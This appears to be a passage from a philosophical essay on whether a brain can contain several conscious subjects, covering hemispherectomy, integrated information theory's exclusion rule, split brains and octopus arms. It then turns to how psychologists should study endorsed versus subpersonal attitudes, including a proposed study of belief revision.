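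Fischer and colleagues concentrate on the first premise, which they doubt for two reasons. One is that most theories of consciousness rely on people's reports. If people report an experience whenever their brains show a certain kind of recurrent processing, researchers have found something that accompanies consciousness in humans, but they haven't shown that anything with recurrent processing is conscious. Otherwise we could argue that electrons are conscious, because an electron influences other particles and they influence it in turn. This is a good reason not to extend the theories to subsystems, but it doesn't show that subsystems are unconscious, since reports can't settle that either, as Block's puzzle about modules shows.

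The other reason to doubt that a human brain contains many fly-sized subjects is more damaging. Standard functionalism says that a state is conscious if it has the right relations to sensory input, other mental states and behaviour. A human brain has over 400,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, but even if flies are conscious, a fly-sized group of human neurons is very unlikely to be connected in the same way. A fly's neurons evolved to keep a whole fly alive, whereas a similar number in someone's visual cortex evolved to make a small contribution to what she does. Fischer and colleagues also think that some functions consciousness may need, such as selective attention, are unlikely to occur thousands of times in one brain. People's extra neurons more plausibly give them sharper senses and finer categories.

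This objection doesn't rely on language or avowal, which flies also lack. The state that registers disparity contributes to an estimate of depth and does little else, so a functionalist has no particular reason to think anything experiences it. She would have more reason if neuroscientists found a subsystem that learned, attended and chose on its own.

Fischer and colleagues give the hypothesis a very low probability, without naming a figure, but they show why someone might still take it seriously. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's about 220 million, so if there were one subject for every 220 million neurons, a human brain would contain about 400. Someone who gave each premise a probability of 0.2, a figure they use only as an illustration, would then expect a human brain to contain this many subjects on average:

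*0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) × 1 ≈ 17*

Almost all of the 17 comes from the 400, which comes from dividing up neurons without considering how they are connected. Fischer and colleagues recommend against acting on such estimates, partly because the probabilities are so fragile.

### Removing part of a conscious brain

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by removing or disconnecting one hemisphere of the brain. Some patients later finish college and hold regular jobs, so one hemisphere, connected to the body, can evidently support consciousness. Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, argues that the surviving hemisphere must have been conscious before the operation as well. An ordinary brain would then have at least three minds, one for each hemisphere and one for the whole.

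Blackmon assumes that a thing's experiences depend only on its own internal physical properties. He then considers what it is like to lose a hemisphere. In an online comment, he gives the example of realizing that one can no longer speak or lift one arm. To experience such a loss, a patient must first have experienced interacting with the hemisphere she lost. Blackmon thinks this earlier experience depended on the other hemisphere, because that was the part of the brain doing the interacting. He makes the same argument from the Wada test, in which doctors anaesthetize one hemisphere for a few minutes, ask the patient to name and remember objects, and later repeat the procedure on the other side.

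The argument doesn't show that the patient's hemisphere had an experience of its own while it was still receiving signals from the other one. She may remember speaking easily, but she did that with her whole brain. Losing those signals also changes a hemisphere, so it might become a separate subject only then.

Blackmon's extension of the argument to single neurons avoids the second problem. Neurons die all the time without making anyone unconscious. If one dies and nothing else in the brain changes for a moment, the rest of the brain is conscious. The rest was in the same internal state just before the neuron died, so if consciousness depends only on internal states, it was conscious then too. The same reasoning applies to every other neuron, so the brain already contained billions of overlapping conscious systems.

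Blackmon accepts this conclusion, which the philosopher Peter Unger had called incredible. Thomas Nagel worried that if we allow even two minds in an ordinary brain, the number we stop at will be arbitrary. Blackmon answers that we didn't know how much brain a mind needs to begin with.

A critic might compare the brain to a football team. When the referee sends a player off, the remaining ten are the team, but there weren't eleven teams of ten on the pitch beforehand, because whether ten players are the team depends on who else is playing. Similarly, the remainder of the brain might be a conscious system only once the last neuron outside it has gone. This reply seems natural, but it means giving up Blackmon's principle that consciousness depends only on what is inside a system.

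Even if the argument from single neurons succeeds, it doesn't show that the visual system experiences disparity. It shows only that a brain contains many subjects, each made up of all but one of its neurons. Each would see almost exactly what the person sees, and would say and endorse the same things.

Researchers can test the first premise of the earlier argument more directly by studying hemispheres disconnected by surgery. After a hemispherotomy, the disconnected hemisphere stays alive in the skull but gets no sensory input and can't control the body. Anil Seth says in Scientific American that very little is known about what happens inside it. Neuroscience News' *Can a Disconnected Brain Be Conscious?* describes a study that used scalp electrodes and found slow waves in the isolated hemispheres of awake patients, sometimes years after surgery. Such waves are typical of deep sleep and anaesthesia,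 and suggest little or no awareness. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, reached a similar conclusion after scanning two children. Isolated hemispheres keep some of the organised activity of a healthy brain at rest, but that isn't enough to show that they are conscious.

If half a brain loses consciousness in isolation, a much smaller visual module seems unlikely to keep it. But researchers have linked slow waves to unconsciousness only by studying whole people, so they can't be sure the link holds for an isolated hemisphere. The operation also cut off signals that might have kept the hemisphere awake, so its state afterward doesn't show whether it had experiences of its own before.

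### Integrated information theory's exclusion rule

Under integrated information theory's exclusion rule, a system is conscious only if it has more phi, the theory's measure of integration, than every system that overlaps with it, including the smaller systems inside it and the larger ones that contain it. A whole brain and the same brain minus one neuron therefore can't both be subjects, and a visual module can't be a subject if it lies inside the part of the brain with the most phi. The rule still permits a separate subject elsewhere in the brain if it has more phi than every system it overlaps with.

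Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, finds it unclear how this rule about physical systems is related to the axiom behind it, that every experience is definite. A more common complaint is that the rule makes consciousness depend on a system's surroundings. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, compares having the most phi to being the tallest person in the room, which someone can stop being without getting shorter if a taller person walks in.

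Mørch describes a patient whose two hemispheres have separate streams of consciousness because the bridge between them is damaged. If the bridge heals, the phi of the combined system eventually exceeds that of either hemisphere. Each hemisphere then stops being a subject, although in principle nothing inside it has to change. Mørch also imagines connecting brains in an enormous grid, arranged so that its phi grows with its size. After perhaps a trillion brains, adding one more could make the grid conscious and every person in it unconscious, including people too far away for the new brain to have affected them. Giulio Tononi told Mørch that random noise in the connections would limit the grid's phi. Mørch accepts that this might prevent such a grid in practice, but thinks a noiseless one is possible in principle.

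Blackmon (2021) objects in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems* that the theory could count only one of two physically identical systems as conscious, because the other was part of something with more phi. Blackmon thinks the theory has to drop the exclusion rule to avoid this.

Other theories face much the same choice. If we removed one neuron from a global workspace, what remained would usually still be one, so every brain that contains one contains many. A theorist could say that only the largest is conscious, but then whether a workspace is conscious would depend on what else is attached to it. If only the smallest were conscious, its surroundings wouldn't matter, but a child's consciousness couldn't grow as the workspace in her brain did. Mørch concludes that almost any theory has to reject one of three claims: that consciousness doesn't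 depend on surroundings, that conscious systems don't overlap, or that more fundamental properties make up consciousness. She suggests that integrated information theory would do best to reject the third.

The exclusion rule implies that a group of neurons is a subject only if no further neuron belongs to the same working system. That is plausible, but it is a weak defence of the rule, which also implies that somebody could stop being conscious because of a connection on the other side of the planet. This is much harder to believe.

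### A panpsychist's visual cortex

Fischer and colleagues' functional objection has less force against panpsychists, who believe that consciousness exists throughout nature, even in the simplest particles. Many of them think that human consciousness is built from the consciousness of smaller things, which suggests that the brain contains subjects of intermediate size. In *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, Coleman (2025) imagines a letter from one such subject, his visual cortex, which complains that it has to process whatever he chooses to look at and never gets to do anything for itself.

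The letter is a joke, but its argument is serious. A human visual cortex has between four and six billion neurons, far more than a cat's whole brain. If complexity makes something a subject, a rule that excludes the visual cortex will exclude cats too. A panpsychist could say that only particles and whole animals are subjects, but Coleman thinks the only reason to adopt this rule would be to avoid the conclusion.

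Mørch has argued elsewhere that two subjects can't share a single experience. Coleman replies that they wouldn't need to, because his visual cortex could have its own visual experience while he had a separate one with the same content, as if he had received a copy. The two subjects would have overlapping neurons without sharing an experience.

Coleman has a good case that panpsychists can't easily deny that parts of a brain have experiences of their own, but he doesn't offer evidence for panpsychism. Even a panpsychist could doubt that the visual cortex would resent its work, since it has no obvious use for thoughts about its own life. Coleman also allows that the writer may be mistaken about which part of him it is.

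### Split brains and octopus arms

Patients whose surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main connection between the hemispheres, seem to offer better evidence of a second subject. Blackmon describes an experiment with a patient called Joe, who briefly saw "toad" on his left, where only his right hemisphere could register it, and "stool" on his right. When the experimenter asked what he had seen, he said "stool". His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, drew a toad. After he had said "stool" aloud, it also drew a stool, but never a toadstool. Information from the two hemispheres had apparently not combined as it would in other people.

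Elizabeth Schechter argues that such patients house two subjects. Each hemisphere can support experience, but the patient can't report or reason from both sets of contents together. Schechter infers that no subject experiences both sets together. In a companion study for Rethink Priorities, Gottlieb calls this inference highly contentious and cites Block's interpretation of Sperling as a reason to doubt it. If a viewer can experience twelve letters together without being able to use them all together, Joe might have experienced both words together too. Evidence that people can experience more than they can report or reason from would therefore weaken one of the best arguments for a second subject.

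Of the other philosophers, some think a split-brain patient has two subjects of experience only under experimental conditions, and others think the patient has only one throughout. Gottlieb puts the probability that there is more than one at up to 0.1. Even if there are two, it doesn't follow that people with an intact corpus callosum also have two.

An octopus's arms have much of their own neural machinery, and some philosophers have wondered whether the animal contains nine subjects of experience, one for the brain and one for each arm. An amputated arm can still grasp things and flinches from a pin, but people with completely severed spinal cords can also pull their legs away from things they can't feel. In a study by Robyn Crook, octopuses groomed the place where she had injected acid and stopped when she gave them a painkiller, which suggests that they were in pain. But the signals seem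 to have been processed in the central brain, so Gottlieb suggests that the octopus felt pain in its arm and the arm itself felt nothing.

Gottlieb gives a probability of 0.025 to the hypothesis that octopuses normally contain up to nine subjects, and 0.035 to the hypothesis that they do so only in rare circumstances, such as after amputation. These are one philosopher's judgments, and they depend on his starting assumption that an animal contains one subject unless there is good evidence of more. They also cover only subjects that can feel good or bad, which excludes an arm with only neutral sensations. The probability that arms experience anything at all should therefore be somewhat higher.

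### When the number of subjects has no exact answer

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole* that there may sometimes be no definite whole number of conscious subjects in a brain. They use "conscious subject" to mean a bundle of experiences that someone has together, such as tasting cake, feeling warm tea in the mouth and remembering childhood all at once.

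They borrow an example from Luke Roelofs in which two people's brains are joined one neural connection at a time until there is a single subject. The number of subjects might stay the same throughout, there might never have been any, the number might drop from two to one at a single connection, or the change might be gradual. Only radical panpsychists and people who deny that conscious subjects exist are likely to accept either of the first two possibilities. The third is hard to believe because one connection makes so little difference to how the brains work. That leaves gradual change, with a period in which there is neither definitely one subject nor definitely two.

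Most theories of consciousness allow for cases in which a brain has no definite whole number of subjects. A global workspace might make some information available to every system in the brain and other information to only half of them, and the theory doesn't specify exactly how much sharing makes one subject. Integrated information theory is an exception because its mathematics always gives a whole number. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think this counts against the theory, since a tiny difference in structure could then make an enormous difference to the number of subjects.

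Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that we should expect to be unable to imagine two experiences that are neither fully together nor fully apart, even if such experiences exist. To imagine what it is like to have both, we would have to bring them together in our own minds, and then they would no longer be only partly unified. This answers an objection to partly unified experiences but doesn't show that they exist, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson take no position on whether ordinary people have any. Their positive argument depends on sudden jumps being implausible, and such jumps are quite implausible if consciousness arises from the gradual organisation of many small parts.

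Schwitzgebel and Nelson also consider two alien brains that share some tissue. If each has a million experiences of its own and they share only the faint sound of a motor, there are two subjects with one experience in common. If they share a million experiences and differ only in that one experiences a green dot and the other a red dot, it seems better to count a single, very slightly divided subject. They think that counting two subjects, as we can count two sets that share nearly all their members, would misdescribe a system that works almost exactly like one subject.

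The same reasoning suggests a better response to Blackmon's billions of minds than accepting them or adding an exclusion rule. If a brain and the same brain without one neuron share nearly all their experiences, counting them as two subjects is as misleading as counting the aliens as two. Counting a visual module that experienced disparity as a separate subject would not be misleading in the same way, because the woman looking at Julesz's patterns would not share that experience.

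## What research should study, and with what methods

To explain how a woman sees depth, vision scientists have to study how her visual system measures retinal disparity, whether or not any part of her brain experiences it. Asking her won't help, because she is unaware of this measurement. Theories of functional role cover states like this one, and theories of representation probably do too. This alone doesn't show that psychologists should pay less attention to what people say and stand by.

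### From scope to priority

The tempting argument has one stated premise:

1. Theories of functional role, consciousness and representation apply to states that nobody endorses as well as to endorsed ones.
2. So research should turn away from endorsed states.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The theory of natural selection applies to every organism, and most organisms are microbes, but biologists don't have to give up studying elephants. The scope of a theory is a matter of where it is true. How important something is depends on what we want to know and what we would do with the answer. To make the argument valid, we would have to add something like this:

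*If a theory applies to endorsed and unendorsed states alike, we will learn more that is worth knowing from further research on the unendorsed ones, and research should go where we will learn most.*

That may be true in a particular field at a particular time. A linguist who wants to know how people form plurals would learn little from another survey of what speakers think they do. But it is false for a hospital that wants to know whether its patients really agree to their operations, because the hospital needs to find out what they stand by after considering the risks. For the same reason, someone who thinks that people's considered convictions matter most can't conclude that a theory of representation may ignore everything else.

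Choosing which states to study also doesn't settle which methods to use. Julesz relied on his viewers' reports of depth to study processing they couldn't report, and a researcher can study an endorsed belief by watching what someone does.

Whether research should centre on avowed attitudes or on subpersonal processing depends on the question. Many of the questions people ask psychologists are about why someone acts as she does, and there is a good case for answering those by studying how avowed attitudes and subpersonal processing are related.

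### The interface problem

José Bermúdez used the name "interface problem" for the question of how everyday explanations of what people do relate to lower-level explanations, such as those that cite activity across populations of neurons. For example, an everyday explanation might be that a man crosses the road because he believes that the dog outside the bakery bites. The problem is to say how this explanation relates to one that traces signals from his retina to his legs.

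Autonomists such as McDowell and Hornsby think that the everyday explanation needs no support from the neural one. They can still be interested in the man's neurons, but they don't expect a discovery about neurons to correct what we say about his reasons.

Reductive answers connect the two explanations more closely. Drayson's entry on the distinction in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two ways to do this. One is to divide a person's capacity into simpler ones, as Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch did in 1974 with working memory. They explained how people do mental arithmetic by positing a component that rehearses speech-like sounds, another that handles images and spatial movement, and a third that coordinates them. The other is to look for symbols in the brain that mirror the steps of a person's thinking. Researchers taking this second approach would look for a separate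 counterpart in the man's brain for each step in his reasoning about the dog, whereas the components of working memory needn't correspond to any step.

A third version uses Marr's levels. Jurjako (2025), in *How general are Marr’s levels of analysis?*, suggests that everyday psychology tells us what task a system performs, while cognitive scientists and neuroscientists find out how it performs it. Bermúdez doubted that this could work for a whole mind, because Marr's method needs a well-defined task, which early vision has and a person seems to lack. Jurjako replies with active inference, a theory on which everything the brain does serves to keep an organism's sensory input close to what it expects. On this theory, a person chooses the course of action with the lowest expected free energy:

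*expected free energy = −(expected information gain) − (expected fit with preferred outcomes)*

The man could walk on and see whether the dog is there, which would give him information, or cross at once, which better fits his preference not to be bitten. Jurjako associates gaining information with beliefs and satisfying preferences with desires.

This shows how a reduction might work, but it is of limited use for planning a study. Jurjako acknowledges that the underlying principle can't be tested if it is purely mathematical, and that critics think it blurs the differences between mechanisms such as those for reward. The formula also treats a preference the man would defend the same way as one he would be ashamed of.

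The remaining possibility is that each kind of explanation can lead researchers to revise the other. Psychologists started with the everyday notion of memory, but H.M.'s mirror drawing led them to distinguish different kinds of memory. Conversely, when GY gave different answers to "Did you see it?" and "Were you aware of it?", researchers had to reconsider what they thought they knew about processing in his damaged visual system.

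### Doing without a personal level

In *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, Rupert recommends that philosophers stop distinguishing a personal level from a subpersonal one. He still expects beliefs and conscious states to appear in good scientific models, and denies only that they occupy a separate level that we could study on its own.

Rupert mainly objects to the habit of setting evidence aside because it is subpersonal. The philosopher Lisa Miracchi, for example, denies that seeing a waterfall and hallucinating one must have an underlying mental state in common. Vision scientists posit computational states that might occur in both cases, but Miracchi can accept this because she thinks such states are subpersonal and only provide a basis for the person's ability to see. Rupert compares this to a molecular biologist ignoring a finding from biochemistry because it belongs to a different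 level. The biologist would have to show that the finding made no difference to her question, and Rupert thinks philosophers of mind should have to do the same.

Rupert also considers a proposal that would give avowal a special place by defining personal-level states as the ones that produce verbal reports. If neuroscientists found that these states depend on particular areas of the brain, he accepts that this would be a real difference, but not one of level, because activity in the prefrontal cortex isn't at a different level from activity in the part of the thalamus that relays visual signals. This is a good argument against a separate level, but not against studying avowals, since two states can differ in important ways without being at different levels.

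Autonomists could say that cognitive science has to explain capacities we already know people have. Tyler Burge, for instance, writes that vision science assumes people sometimes see things roughly as they are. In *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, Rupert objects that scientists have to model data, such as people's reports of how a shape is oriented, and learn from the models whether people see accurately. He says he has found no case in which cognitive scientists rejected a better model of their data because it clashed with an armchair claim about persons.

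Rupert may well be right about how scientists choose between models, but they also have to decide which data to collect. He quotes Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1958 that a theory of problem solving should predict how a problem solver performs on "specified tasks". People choose those tasks, usually to test an ability they already care about. Rupert allows that everyday ideas about human capacities can suggest experiments and hypotheses. That is reason enough to keep studying endorsed beliefs, though it doesn't justify rejecting a result because it conflicts with common sense.

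### How varied the personal level is

Westfall thinks the distinction is worth keeping, but no one could use his version to set evidence aside. He compares being personal with being money. A piece of metal is a dime because of how the mint made it and because people accept rules about what counts as a dime, whereas water is water because of its chemistry, whatever people think. Likewise, he thinks pains, skills and character traits are personal because everyday psychology has categories for them. If so, researchers have no reason to expect them to share a mechanism.

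Dimes are real, and economists study money even though different forms of money have no chemical makeup in common. Rupert could answer that economists study money because of what it does, and that psychologists can study beliefs and traits in the same way without asking whether these are personal. The choice between the two views would probably make little difference to laboratory research.

The variety of personal states also affects the interface problem. Evidence can favour one of autonomy, reduction and revision over the others only if all three are competing answers to the same question. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* holds that they are, because all sides share a neutral distinction. Drayson, however, thinks that autonomists are really contrasting reasons with causes. Dänzer's thin version of the distinction would serve as the shared one, and even Rupert could accept it, because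 it sorts statements without committing anyone to levels.

If Westfall is right, the best answer to the interface problem may differ from state to state. Everyday explanations that appeal to character traits might need a lot of revision, while those that appeal to beliefs might correspond fairly closely to brain processes. Psychologists therefore don't have to solve the problem in general before they study a particular belief.

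### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Avowals | What someone is willing to stand by, and what an experience is like for her | She may be cautious or want to please, and she may have no access to the state that guides her |
| Indirect measures, such as response times | Influences that she can't report or would rather not | Scores vary from day to day, and several different states could produce the same score |
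| Behaviour over time | Whether a state guides her in many situations, and whether a change lasts | Habit, convenience or pressure from others could lead to the same behaviour |
| Neural data | When and where the brain holds some information, even in someone who can't speak | The brain may hold information that she neither uses nor experiences |

The best mix of methods depends on which property a researcher is investigating. Studies of phenomenal consciousness depend on reports at some point, since even no-report studies use signs that earlier participants' reports validated. Reports matter less in studies of representation, where an experimenter can often learn more from a pattern of errors. A functional role includes many causes and effects, so no single measure will reveal all of it.

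An experiment can also show how avowed and unavowed attitudes combine. Rupert describes two studies that Marco Perugini published in 2005, one on smoking and one on snacks. Perugini measured people's explicit attitudes with questionnaires and their implicit ones with Implicit Association Tests, and compared three models of how these lead to behaviour. Let *E* be someone's explicit attitude, *I* her implicit attitude and *B* the strength of some behaviour. In the additive model, each attitude makes its own contribution:

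*B = a + bE + cI*

In the interactive model, the contribution of each also depends on the other:

*B = a + bE + cI + dEI*

The third model is a double dissociation, in which explicit attitudes produce deliberate behaviour and implicit attitudes produce spontaneous behaviour.

The double dissociation model best fitted the results for snacks, but the interactive model best fitted those for smoking. In the interactive model, a one-unit difference in the implicit attitude changes the behaviour by *c + dE*, where *E* is the explicit attitude. If *c* were 0.2 and *d* were 0.1, the change would be 0.3 for someone with an explicit attitude of 1 and 0.1 for someone with an explicit attitude of −1. We then couldn't say how much implicit attitudes matter without also asking people what they think, and a study that measured only one attitude would miss the interaction.

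Both experiments are fairly old, and later reviews found that the Implicit Association Test predicts behaviour weakly. Smoking might also have shaped the smokers' attitudes as much as their attitudes led them to smoke. Perugini's method is therefore more useful here than his results. As Rupert points out, even where a double dissociation fits the data, that alone gives us no reason to think a person can tell by introspection what her explicit attitudes contribute to her behaviour.

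### Finding out whether someone has given up a belief

Suppose Joan believes that a flavouring in tinned soup gives people headaches, but large, careful trials have shown that it doesn't. She reads about the trials and says she has changed her mind. How could psychologists find out whether she has given up the belief or only changed what she says she believes?

Researchers could recruit several hundred people who share her belief and randomly assign half to read about the trials and half to read about something unrelated. They would test everyone before the reading, a day after it and three months after it.

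Researchers would measure avowal by asking participants privately whether the flavouring causes headaches. They could also let participants bet on the result of a new trial, which would give them a reason to say what they believe rather than what they think the researchers want to hear.

They would then need a task that uses the belief without drawing attention to it. In what looks like a separate study, each person could read 40 short descriptions of strangers' days, estimate how likely each stranger was to have a headache that evening, and be paid for accuracy. Half the descriptions would mention a meal containing the flavouring, among other details such as a bad night's sleep or a long drive. The other half would match them in everything else. Let *w* be a person's average estimate for the first half minus her average for the second. If *w* is 30 percentage points, she is treating the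 flavouring as a serious cause of headaches.

The researchers would compare the change in *w* between the group that read about the trials and the other group. If *w* fell from 30 to 6 in the first group and from 30 to 26 in the second, reading about the trials would have lowered it by 20 points, in addition to the 4-point drop from practice and the passage of time.

Researchers could also record what people choose for lunch over the three months, but lunch choices are a poor test by themselves. Joan might keep avoiding soup out of habit, or because she has come to dislike it. Her predictions about strangers' headaches are a better test because she has never made such predictions before, so she has no habit to fall back on. If her avowal and *w* both change while her lunches stay the same, she has probably given up the belief but kept the habit.

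Suppose instead that her avowal changes and *w* stays at 30. She may still have the old belief, or she may have a new one that doesn't come to mind while she is making predictions, much as a man can know that the library is closed on Mondays and still set off for it. To separate these possibilities, the researchers could remind her of the trials before half of the descriptions:

| Her predictions after she says she has changed her mind | Likely explanation |
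|---|---|
| *w* is near 0 with or without a reminder | She has given up the belief |
| *w* is near 0 only after a reminder | She has a new belief, but the old one guides her when the new one doesn't come to mind |
| *w* stays near 30 even after a reminder | Her avowal has changed, but the state behind her predictions has not |

The last pattern would be the clearest evidence of a change in avowal alone. If it appeared after three months but not after a day, the old belief had probably come back. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would expect the middle pattern if the mind kept the two beliefs in separate stores. Schwitzgebel would say that Joan is in between believing and not believing. All three could agree that a reminder would help her, even if they disagreed about what she believes.

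Scanning her brain would add little at present, because nobody knows which pattern of activity would distinguish believing that the flavouring causes headaches from merely considering the idea. A timed test of her associations would be easy to include, but it might measure only her dislike of the soup.

A difference between the groups wouldn't show that Joan herself had changed. If *r* is the correlation between two sittings of a test, and we treat all of the instability as measurement error, chance alone makes individual change scores vary with a standard deviation of:

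*SD × √(2(1 − r))*

Here *SD* is the standard deviation of people's scores at a single sitting. With *r* = 0.54, the average that Gawronski and colleagues found for implicit measures, the result is 0.96 *SD*. Joan's score would therefore have to change by about 1.9 standard deviations before chance became an unlikely explanation. For direct questions, with *r* = 0.75, it would have to change by about 1.4. If the errors were independent, testing her five times before and five times after, and comparing the averages, would reduce the change needed on implicit measures to about 0.8. Psychologists who want to say what one person believes therefore have to test her repeatedly.

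### Why endorsed states still matter

When we hold people responsible for what they do, we usually care about what they had decided and would stand by. We blame a man who moves his employer's money into his own account partly because he chose to, and we would think differently if he had mistyped a number. Drayson's encyclopedia entry notes that some philosophers use "person" to mean a reflective agent who can be responsible for her actions, while most cognitive scientists mean any individual with a mind, and will ascribe personality traits to a rat. If an attitude belongs to a person only when she can introspect and endorse it, the biased manager's bias isn't hers, but if it only has to guide her behaviour, it is. Psychologists who report that participants "have" a bias should say which they mean, because readers may rely on the report when deciding whom to blame.

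The manager may be to blame for a reaction she disowns, so responsibility can depend on more than endorsement. To judge whether she is to blame, we need to know whether her reaction can change in response to her considered view of the applicants, so research should study both the reaction and the view.

Self-governance also depends on endorsed states. If Joan learns that she still predicts headaches from the flavouring unless something reminds her of the trials, she can put a note on the cupboard. A psychologist who had measured only *w* could predict what she would do. To tell whether she would regard a lower *w* as an improvement, the psychologist would also have to know what she thinks when she considers the evidence.

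The connection with justification is more controversial. Westfall cites Jack Lyons's view that a person's own beliefs can be part of her evidence but subpersonal ones cannot. Suppose a doctor's visual system registers a faint pattern in an X-ray, and she suspects a fracture without knowing why. The state of her visual system explains her suspicion, but she can't offer it to a colleague as a reason to operate. The colleague might still trust her if her suspicions had usually been right. He would then be relying on her record, which he could state and defend, even though she couldn't say what she had seen.
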